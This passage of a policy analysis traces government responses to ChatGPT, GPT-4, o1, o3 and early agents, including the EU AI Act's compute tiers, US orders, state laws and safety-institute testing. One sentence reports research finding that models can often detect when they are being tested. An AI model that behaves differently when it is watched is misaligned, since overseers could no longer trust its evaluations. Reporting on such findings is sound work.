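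ChatGPT also slowed the law down. In November 2022 the Council expected Parliament's committees to vote in the first quarter of 2023. By late April they still had not voted, and Euractiv's *MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models* (2023) attributed the delay to ChatGPT, which had "brutally disrupted the debate".

In the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for foundation models because they feared for their own start-ups. According to Genna (2024) in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, the dispute could have wrecked the agreement right up to the end. To break the deadlock, negotiators divided the models into two tiers, with light duties for all and heavier ones for models that posed a "systemic risk".

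The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (28 November 2023) set out two main ways for a model to enter the upper tier. A model could qualify if its capabilities matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models, and any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations would be presumed to meet this test. A model could also qualify because of its reach, and would be presumed to do so once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

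So the law's drafters made both capability and spread grounds for applying it. They wanted it to cover a very capable model that few people used, as well as a widely used model that was not at the frontier.

The two sides reached a deal on 9 December after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). They lowered the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Wolff and colleagues describe this tier as part of Parliament's June amendments, but the announcements they cite for it date from December.

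| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with exceptions for open source |
| Who decides the duties | The Commission, after the law is in force | Parliament, in the law itself | Both institutions in the law, with codes of practice for detail |
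| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on copyright in training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | No | No | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations |

Before ChatGPT, EU governments were already planning to regulate general-purpose AI and to make its providers help the companies that build on it. After ChatGPT, negotiators added duties on the model itself, copyright rules, a stricter tier for the most capable models, and an AI Office inside the Commission to enforce them.

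Those additions matter because, under the Council's version, a company could have avoided most of its duties by adding a few lines to its instructions, and the Commission might have taken until about 2026 to work out the rest. General-purpose AI was already on the EU's agenda, but ChatGPT's launch led the EU to replace weak, postponed rules with fairly detailed ones.

### Three readings of the year

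Since most of these measures followed both launches, there are three plausible readings of what caused them, and they predict somewhat different records.

| Reading | Dates | Reasons officials gave | Wording of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | Much activity before 14 March, and more of the same afterwards | A popular chatbot and its everyday harms | Chatbots, personal data, misinformation |
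| GPT-4 as the real alarm | Little before 14 March and a sharp change after it | GPT-4's abilities and the speed of progress | The most capable models |
| ChatGPT opened the agenda and GPT-4 supplied the content | Attention and loose proposals first, more specific measures later | Both | Chatbots at first, the most capable models later |

GPT-4 alone cannot have caused the alarm, because Lieu's resolution and the February proposal in Parliament came before its release. Most of the AI bills in those 28 states almost certainly did too, since LexisNexis counted them only ten days after GPT-4 came out.

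The negotiators' plan of 14 March is even better evidence. They presented it on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, so they must have written it without seeing what the model could do. Their definition covered systems "trained on broad data at scale" and designed for general output. Parliament's definition of a foundation model in June was almost word for word the same, so the core of its rules predates GPT-4.

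It is harder to tell from dates what prompted the later measures. Every measure that went beyond a proposal came after GPT-4's release on 14 March, but governments need months to found an institute or draft an executive order, so those measures would have come after that date even if GPT-4 had never existed. The one exception is Italy, where the Garante acted within sixteen days of the release. It objected to ChatGPT's handling of personal data and lack of age checks, and those objections would have applied equally to the November version.

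The reasons officials gave also point mostly to ChatGPT. Tudorache said it had revealed a "blind spot" in the EU's policymaking, and Clark said the change in his Washington audiences came when it went viral.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because people used the name "ChatGPT" for different things. From March 2023, subscribers to ChatGPT could use GPT-4 inside it. When a senator or a journalist spoke of "ChatGPT" that summer, they could have meant the free chatbot, the paid version with GPT-4, or generative AI in general. Wolff and colleagues themselves write that ChatGPT "now runs on GPT-4". Counting how often officials mentioned each name would therefore attribute some of GPT-4's effect to ChatGPT.

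### The pause letter

The clearest reaction to GPT-4 came from outside government. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

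The choice of GPT-4 as the threshold doesn't prove that GPT-4 caused the letter, because anyone who wanted to halt progress at its current level that month would have named the best model then available, whatever had alarmed them. A footnote is more informative. It supports the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" with two papers about GPT-4, OpenAI's technical report and a study by Microsoft researchers called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The letter does not mention ChatGPT at all.

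However, the letter also said that laboratories had been locked in an out-of-control race in "recent months". GPT-4 was only a week old, so this must refer partly to the rush of rival products after ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore had some influence even on this letter, which is the strongest evidence of an independent reaction to GPT-4.

Legislators soon took up the pause letter. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) published their own call to action, according to Inquirer's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). All of them were working on the AI Act, and they came from parties of the left and the right. They wrote that "widespread public access to powerful AI" and "exponential performance improvements over the last year" had made them pause and reflect on their work. They rejected some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed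 that AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules for foundation models and asked Biden and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to call a world summit.

This statement is the closest the record comes to officials explaining their own motives, and it gave use and capability equal weight. The officials had a reason to be diplomatic, since twelve politicians had to agree on the wording. Their lead negotiators had also presented a version of the promised rules a month earlier, on the day of GPT-4's release, so the pause letter and GPT-4 may have given them better arguments for a plan they already had.

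### From everyday harms to the most capable models

The wording of the measures changed over the year, and this is the best evidence that GPT-4 contributed something. In March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was concerned with privacy, accuracy and children. By the autumn, officials in several countries were writing about frontier models, and governments at the Bletchley summit discussed catastrophic risks. Biden's reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than developers had used for any model known at the time, so it was aimed at future systems.

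The EU's threshold is more informative because it separates the two products. Wolff and colleagues cite press reports that put GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT launched on, at around 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 slightly above 10²⁵. The line that negotiators chose in December therefore falls between the two models. Their November draft set it at 10²⁶, so computing power alone would not have put GPT-4 in the upper tier, though its test results, its number of business users or a decision by the AI Office still could have. GPT-3.5 would have fallen into the ordinary tier, which starts at 10²³ operations under the Commission's later guidelines, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

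It is hard to imagine negotiators choosing that line without GPT-4, but they might still have created an upper tier. The idea that the most capable systems need special rules is older than either product, and most of the work that the pause letter cited on the dangers of advanced AI appeared between 2016 and 2022. When ChatGPT led officials to seek advice, people who had studied those dangers for years had proposals to offer. So did the AI companies, which lawmakers relied on heavily because they lacked expertise of their own. The shift towards frontier models could have come from these advisers as much as from GPT-4.

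GPT-3 is a rough test of what happens when a capable model arrives without a popular product. OpenAI began selling access to it in 2020, and the Commission's proposal in April 2021 included no provisions for models like it. That suggests GPT-4 would have had a much smaller effect on policy if OpenAI had sold it only to programmers and had never released ChatGPT. The test is rough because GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3.

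The Council's 2022 drafts are evidence in the other direction. French officials wrote a section on general-purpose AI six months before ChatGPT, when the public was paying little attention to the subject. Specialists already working on a law can evidently respond to a technology that the public has not noticed. The section was modest, and the officials' colleagues weakened it before the end of the year.

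The record best fits the view that ChatGPT put AI on the policy agenda and GPT-4 supplied some of the content. ChatGPT's role is well supported. The evidence for GPT-4's role is mainly the wording of the pause letter, the members of Parliament's appeal and the EU threshold, and the AI Act shows that much of the content predated both products. ChatGPT alone could explain nearly everything up to April 2023, but it is a less convincing explanation for rules on models ten or a hundred times larger than its own.

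Governments reacted strongly in the months after GPT-4's launch, but no one can say how much of that reaction was due to GPT-4, because it launched so soon after ChatGPT and most people encountered it inside ChatGPT. GPT-4 therefore cannot show whether large capability gains draw weak or strong responses from governments.

### What lasted

Many of the fastest measures were also the shortest-lived. Italy's restriction kept ChatGPT offline for about four weeks. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the judge decided the case almost entirely on a procedural point. The ruling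 leaves open whether the Garante was right about ChatGPT.

Lieu's resolution expired with that Congress, and President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The companies' voluntary commitments never had legal force. The two safety institutes lacked powers, but both survived a change of government, though under new names.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have lasted best. EU member states approved the final text in February 2024, and the duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act is also the only major measure on the list that was well under way before ChatGPT. Public attention in 2023 made it stricter, and the EU's slow procedure kept it progressing long after that attention had faded. Biden's order took far less time to produce, and his successor revoked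 it with a signature.

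## How did governments react to reasoning models and early agents, from 2024 to early 2026?

Reasoning models are a cleaner test than GPT-4 of whether governments respond to capability gains. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, no new product on ChatGPT's scale had just come out, and only paying users could try the model. A strong reaction to o1 would therefore have been a response to its capability, or at least to news about it.

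### The three months after o1

On the day of the release, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a hearing on AI for the following Tuesday. The timing was almost certainly a coincidence, since they had already lined up witnesses. According to their press release (Public, 2024), it was their subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress.

One witness did bring up o1. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI after three years over its approach to safety, called it "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk" because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He asked for mandatory outside testing before and after release, and for legal protection for whistleblowers.

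In the hearing record published by Hendrix (2024) in *Transcript*, neither senator's opening statement mentions o1. Blumenthal talked about election falsehoods, sexual images of schoolchildren and scams that use cloned voices. He also worried about artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person), which he said might be one to three years away. So he was concerned about future capabilities, but o1 doesn't seem to have been the reason.

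Governments' other AI measures that month had been in preparation since before o1's release. The newsletter Transformer reported that companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI-generated sexual abuse images, and that sixty countries had endorsed a plan for military AI. Before the end of September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed three bills on election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for frontier models.

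A House of Representatives task force on AI published its report on 17 December 2024. House leaders had set it up in February, seven months before o1, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). The task force favoured light regulation and, according to the headline of Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*, thought it "unreasonable" to expect Congress to act immediately.

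### What the official testers found

The one clear official response to o1 itself came from the US and UK AI safety institutes, which tested the full version before its release on 5 December. Their access did not depend on alarm about o1. A week before o1-preview came out, Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the US institute had already reached testing agreements with both companies.

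The institutes tested o1 on hacking, biology and software development, with help from specialists at the National Security Agency and other US bodies. They gave it questions to answer and tasks to carry out with software tools, then compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the main scores from *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute.

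| Test | o1 | Best of the comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |

The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on par with the four models they compared it to, apart from some hacking challenges that involved cryptography. They warned that the smaller differences could be noise. The comparison probably understates the gain from reasoning models, because one of the four was o1-preview, which already had much of that gain, and the version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools.

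Even so, an official who cared only about capability and trusted these tests would have had little reason to act urgently, because the tests did not show the jump that appears on the Epoch Capabilities Index. However, the institutes did not publish until 18 December, so the results can't explain why governments did so little in September and October.

### Two dates for o3

When OpenAI announced o3 two days later, the text of the first *International AI Safety Report* was already finished. Britain had commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit, and its AI Safety Institute ran the secretariat (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about o3 before publication on 29 January 2025. He wrote that o3's results were evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and that readers should bear in mind that AI had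 improved since the text was written.

Within six weeks, a government-commissioned document for policymakers warned that o3 could have "profound implications for AI risks". But the experts wrote it independently, and no government had to act on the warning.

The best-known political events of those weeks went the other way. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, a month after OpenAI announced o3 and three months before it released the model. Three days later he issued an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. At the Paris summit on 11 February, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had endorsed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) interprets this as a sign of diverging approaches to governance. (Stanford HAI is a university institute whose yearly AI Index tracks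 AI research, business and policy.)

One important exception was a binding rule aimed at frontier AI, which the Commerce Department issued in mid-January, just before Trump took office. It covered exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some advanced models, the learned numbers that make a model work. The rule came less than four weeks after the o3 announcement, but officials could hardly have written it in that time, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May.

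The picture is very different when counting from the general release on 16 April. Over the next three months, the California Senate passed SB 53, which at the time was a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier models, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Texas enacted an AI law, US senators removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill, and the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models.

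Most of the measures in this count followed schedules unrelated to OpenAI, though their timing makes o3 seem to have set off a small policy surge of its own. State legislatures pass many of their bills in spring and early summer, and the Commission needed its code before the AI Act's duties began in August.

### From o1 to California's SB 53

The best evidence that these releases influenced a law comes from California. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked a group of academics how the state should govern advanced AI. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), came out on 17 June 2025 and has a section on what had changed since the veto.

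In that section, Bommasani and colleagues cite o1, o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to show that models improve when they use more computing power to work out an answer. They cite Operator, which could book reservations and order groceries with little supervision, as a sign that agents were becoming more capable. They also cite developers' warnings about weapons risks and new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them.

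The group did not endorse any bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders test models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm. SB 53 then grew beyond whistleblower protection. By September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Developers of large models must now disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

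Capability gains could plausibly lead to a binding rule this way without much public attention. The law came a year after o1-preview and more than five months after the release of o3, so a count of reactions over three months would have missed it.

The releases of o1 and o3 probably strengthened the case for a law that some Californians had been trying to pass since before either model existed, rather than starting the process. Newsom commissioned the work because of the veto, and the group had published a draft by 18 March, a month before o3 went on general release.

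### The first agents

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, the same day Trump issued his order on American leadership in AI. Stanford HAI's list of major policy events for the following three months includes Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and a Utah law on mental health chatbots, but no rules for agents.

The US and British safety institutes both tested ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. The US institute found security flaws that OpenAI fixed within one business day, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The British institute spent months testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI was describing its own cooperation, so it had reason to make the arrangement sound productive.

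By then the US institute had changed its name and its stated purpose. In June it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* describes the change as a shift towards national security and American leadership. CAISI also renegotiated its testing agreements to suit the new administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presented the tests as a way to protect American AI innovations.

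Of everything governments did, testing therefore followed advances in AI capability most closely. It continued under a president who wanted fewer AI rules, but it was voluntary, small in scale and easy for the public to overlook.

The international report changed too. An early update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

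### Was the reaction "muted"?

The yearly counts seem to show that governments did not lose interest. Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and its 2026 successor. The 2024 entry for witnesses comes from a chart description in Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026).

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative sessions that mentioned AI, 75 countries and territories | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
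| AI laws passed by US states | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| AI-related US federal regulations | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 171 | 221 | – |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 131 | fewer than 102 | 102 |

The first row needs some care because a debate in which fifty speakers mention AI counts once, and Spain alone accounts for a sixth of the 2024 total. The 2026 edition does not continue the series. It also counts national laws differently, so its figure of 11 for the G20 countries in 2025 can't be compared with the previous edition's 40 for 116 countries and territories in 2024.

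The large increases in 2024 are almost no evidence of how governments reacted to o1, which came out in mid-September. California passed more AI laws that year than any other state, and its legislature had finished its session in August. If any AI release caused the jump from 49 state laws to 131, it was an earlier one. Much of the jump may be a delayed reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

AI policy activity grew more slowly in 2025, the first full year after o1's release. States passed 19 more AI laws than in 2024, when the increase had been 82. The number of federal AI regulations stayed flat. Congress heard from fewer witnesses on AI than in 2023, when the number had jumped from 18 to 131. Stanford HAI connects that jump with the arrival of generative AI tools in late 2022. It was the sharpest in any of these series, and no similar jump followed the release of reasoning models.

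The federal totals also count an order that abolishes AI rules the same as one that creates them, because Stanford HAI finds regulations by searching the government's official journal for the phrase "artificial intelligence". In 2024 the health department issued the most regulations, with 14. In 2025 the president's office issued 28 of the 58 regulations, including the order that replaced Biden's policy and the December order against state AI laws. State totals have the same problem. One of the AI laws Montana passed in 2025 creates a "right to compute", which limits how far the government can restrict the use of computers and AI.

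Governments' reactions to each release can fairly be called muted. They did far more about AI in 2025 than in 2022, but o1, o3 and Operator did not make them noticeably more active or more cautious.

### Why there was no visible jump

Delays in passing laws would by themselves make any reaction to a release harder to see. If a release prompted lawmakers to start work on 100 AI bills, and all of them passed at an even rate over a year and a half, it would add between five and six laws a month. That increase would stand out against the roughly 11 AI laws a month that US states passed in 2024. A release that prompted ten such bills would add about one law every two months, too few to notice.

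The releases also came close together, so a senator who introduced a bill in May 2025 might have been reacting to several moderate improvements at once. ChatGPT, by contrast, came after a long period in which most politicians gave language models little attention.

Of the state laws from 2024 and 2025 that Stanford HAI describes, only SB 53 is clearly about the most capable models. The state laws it describes also include bans on deceptive election material, labels for AI-generated images, rules for companion chatbots, and Colorado's law against discrimination in hiring, housing and medical care. By 2024 at least a dozen more states had joined the first five in passing laws on election deepfakes. Legislators have no new reason to pass laws like these when a model gets better at mathematical reasoning.

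Passing a law may not end the delay. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI law in May 2024, but lawmakers later postponed key deadlines to mid-2026 so they could consider changes.

### Rival explanations

Several factors other than the nature of the releases could have kept governments' reaction weak, but the timing rules out some of these factors for some releases.

The change of US government cannot explain the weak first reaction to o1-preview, because Trump took office more than four months after its release. Until then, Joe Biden was president, his order on AI was in force, and his officials had early access to o1. They tested it but took little other visible action. The approaching election, held nearly eight weeks after the release, may still have discouraged officials from starting anything new.

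The change of president explains much of US federal AI policy in 2025. It is hard to imagine a Democratic president repealing Biden's executive order on AI in January, or issuing the December order that set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to whether states avoided conflicting rules. But the change doesn't directly explain why other governments also announced no major measure in response to o1 or o3.

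The fear of losing to China in AI predated DeepSeek R1, though R1's release in January 2025 made it more prominent. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the task force's December 2024 report as built around "the global race for leadership in AI innovation". Rivalry with China also led the Commerce Department to tighten controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China on 2 December 2024, within three months of o1-preview's release. The fear seems to have pushed policy towards restricting exports and away from restricting American developers.

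Companies lobbied against California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed 17 days after the release of o1-preview. But companies had also opposed AI rules in 2023, so their opposition explains a weaker government reaction only if it had grown. There is some evidence that their access to Congress grew, though too late to explain the reaction in autumn 2024. Industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings was 27% in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, about the same as in the previous one, and rose to 37% in 2025. This share is only a rough guide to influence, since not all company witnesses oppose regulation.

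The record from late 2024 fits well with the explanation that governments already had a full agenda. When o1 appeared, the Senate subcommittee had arranged a hearing, the House had a task force at work, the US institute had its testing agreements, and the EU was preparing its code of practice. If officials handled new models through these channels, o1 and o3 should have changed the content of work already in progress, which is roughly what happened with Bengio's report and the California report.

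Governments may have reacted less to reasoning models and early agents than to ChatGPT because the public paid them little attention, or because the policy agenda was already full. Timing can't show which explanation is right, because few people had used o1-preview or Operator in the months after their release, and the agenda was full during the same months. To separate the two, we need a case that drew public attention while the agenda was equally full.

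In August 2025, after a widely reported teenage suicide linked to a chatbot that acted as a companion, US lawmakers and regulators stepped up their scrutiny of such products. In October, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have safety measures for users who express suicidal thoughts. The bill was already moving through the legislature by August, so that month's news did not start it. Still, politicians with crowded agendas made time for a binding rule on a product that was far from the most capable AI available. None of the major measures Stanford HAI lists for that year was a rule for agents.

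The federal government showed the same preference. Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes, in May 2025, and his December order against state AI laws left states free to regulate child safety. These cases make it hard to blame the weak reaction to o3 and Operator entirely on a government unwilling to regulate AI or officials too busy to do so. But they do not prove that salience explains everything, because protecting children is popular whatever technology is involved.

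## Why can a usable product move policy more than a larger capability gain?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 moved the frontier by about six points and ChatGPT moved it by roughly none, yet governments did far more on AI policy in the year after ChatGPT than in the year after o1. This is probably because a capability gain doesn't affect policy directly. People have to try the system, the press has to cover it, politicians have to notice, and somebody has to hand them a proposal before they lose interest. When anyone can use a product, most of these steps happen without extra help, while a better test score tends not to get past the early ones.

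Political scientists worked out much of this sequence decades ago, from cases such as oil spills, earthquakes and American health policy. ChatGPT's launch fits their theories rather loosely.

### Trying the system

Most people who hear about a new AI model hear about it in the news, but they could try ChatGPT the same evening. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between its launch and 1 February 2023. GPT-4 came out six weeks after that period ended, so it played no part in this attention.

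People in programming and mathematical jobs joined the discussion early and were mostly positive, while people who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The general tone grew more critical mainly because these sceptics arrived; the early enthusiasts had not changed their minds. A chatbot that writes essays gives teachers and journalists a stake in AI. The reasoning models improved most at mathematics and programming, so the people best placed to notice were already paying attention.

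Being easy to use isn't enough, however. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E was also new and open to the public before ChatGPT, but it drew much less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest three reasons: more jobs involve text than images, people find AI-written text harder to recognise, and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave ChatGPT extra weight. They did not test these explanations, and the last can't account for the discussion in ChatGPT's first weeks, because Microsoft didn't put OpenAI's technology into Bing until February 2023.

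They also describe the launch as a carefully staged media event, like an Apple presentation. That is hard to reconcile with a "research preview" whose makers expected little of it. Users generated much of the publicity by posting their conversations.

Fear may also have contributed to the surge. In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that lay people's judgements of dozens of hazards varied mainly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic or deadly, and unfamiliarity is high when it is new, hard to observe or poorly understood. Dread mattered more, and the more of it people felt, the more they wanted strict regulation.

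ChatGPT was unfamiliar but did not inspire much dread. Early users shared its funny mistakes along with its successes, and trying it made it more familiar, which should have calmed people, according to Slovic's theory. The theory would better explain alarm about what ChatGPT might lead to, such as machines that nobody can control. A higher benchmark score could raise the same fear, but only in someone who already knows what the benchmark measures.

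### Press coverage and public concern

A chatbot is easier for reporters to write about than a test score, because they can try it, quote its answers and interview a worried teacher within a day. When OpenAI announced o1-preview, for example, one of its main results was a score on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which few readers have taken.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. (The abstract gives a tenfold rise, which these averages don't support.) At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT, so a fair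 amount of the new coverage was about AI more broadly.

The tone changed as well. The share of articles with language about danger or risk rose from 38% to 45%. Two annotators read 400 sentences that contained such language, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Fraud and abuse accounted for much of this increase, but vague references to the threat of AI also roughly doubled.

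Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the rise. Their later period runs to the end of May 2023, after GPT-4's release and the widely reported pause letter. The study is good evidence that press coverage changed that winter and spring, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT alone caused the change.

It is less clear that the coverage frightened anyone. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a Dutch panel several times during 2023 and compared the answers with 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT. The public learned of ChatGPT quickly, but neither the articles nor the answers showed clear signs of a moral panic, a sudden wave of exaggerated fear about a threat to society. Reading more of the coverage made no lasting difference to how people judged ChatGPT's effect on society.

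The two studies may not conflict, because the Dutch team scored the tone of sentences about ChatGPT itself, while Ryazanov and colleagues looked at sentences about AI in general. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still worry about how AI will develop.

American polls do show a jump in that broader worry. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

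| Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Americans' concern about AI jumped once and did not rise again after o1, o3 or the first agents. It had not yet jumped when Pew surveyed Americans in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The increase came at some point in the next eight months, a period that also included GPT-4 and the pause letter.

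The salience of an issue can change while the level of concern about it stays the same. Half of Americans can be uneasy about AI for years without mentioning it to their representatives, and politicians have more reason to react when voters raise a subject than when they only hold an opinion about it.

### How politicians came to notice

Members of Congress seem to have followed the public's lead on AI even before ChatGPT. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He estimated how much one group's weekly output changed when another's rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies. An asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be chance, at the 5% level.

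| Subject | Public's effect on Congress | Newspaper's effect on Congress | Congress's effect on public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4%* | +13.1%* | +2.4%* |
| Innovation and the economy | +20.2%* | +18.0%* | +1.7%* |
| Ethics | +13.1% | +13.6% | +2.8% |
| International competition | +3.7% | +3.7% | +1.4% |

When the public tweeted more about AI, Congress did too, but more tweets from Congress had little effect on the public. A second model, which allowed for delays of up to two weeks, gave a similar result, with public attention explaining 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention.

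The 22% effect is small in absolute terms, at about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. People who tag their tweets #AI are also not representative of voters. Schiff himself warns against reading the result as causal, because an outside event could have prompted both groups to tweet.

He also found that more public discussion of AI's ethical problems did not reliably go with more discussion of them in Congress, which weakens the case that public worry leads to regulation. This may have changed after 2022. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the increase. A scandal or an election in one country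 could not easily explain a surge in four such different legislatures, though GPT-4 might explain part of it.

A single launch may move policy more than years of steady improvement because politicians notice events more readily than trends. John Kingdon, a political scientist, argued in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* that officials learn of problems through indicators, feedback on existing programmes and focusing events. Indicators are routinely collected figures, such as road deaths or the price of hospital care. Benchmark scores are indicators in this sense, but an indicator only works if officials watch it. Legislators know roughly what a normal unemployment rate is, but few could have said what a normal AI benchmark score was, so they learned little from a record score in 2024.

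Kingdon counted disasters, symbols that catch on, and officials' own experiences as focusing events. Thomas Birkland, who has studied such events since the 1990s, considers this too broad. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms people in a particular place or community, or reveals a risk of greater harm there, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time.

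ChatGPT only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials heard of it when everyone else did, but it harmed no one at launch, and no town or group of victims could demand action. Counting it because it revealed possible harms, such as machine-written schoolwork, would make nearly every impressive demonstration a focusing event. The teenage suicide that drew attention to companion chatbots in 2025 fits the definition much better, and ChatGPT is closer to what Kingdon called a symbol. But Covid-19 did not meet Birkland's stricter definition either, and it still took over the agenda of Congress, so the mismatch may be more of a problem for the definition than for the claim that ChatGPT moved politicians.

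Kingdon's mention of personal experience fits 2023 particularly well. Ted Lieu could see what ChatGPT could do without an expert's help, because he had it write his resolution. President Biden tried it too. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI after seeing fake pictures of himself and his dog, reading bad machine-written poetry and hearing cloned voices.

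Reed had reason to portray an engaged president, and his account doesn't separate ChatGPT from the other demonstrations. Direct evidence that using a chatbot changed an official's mind is scarce. Politicians certainly use chatbots now. *Calls for greater transparency* describes software that researchers trained to detect AI-assisted writing in parliamentary motions. On a large set of motions from 2021, before AI writing tools were common, the software wrongly flagged only one complete text. But a politician who drafts motions with a chatbot may well become less worried about AI.

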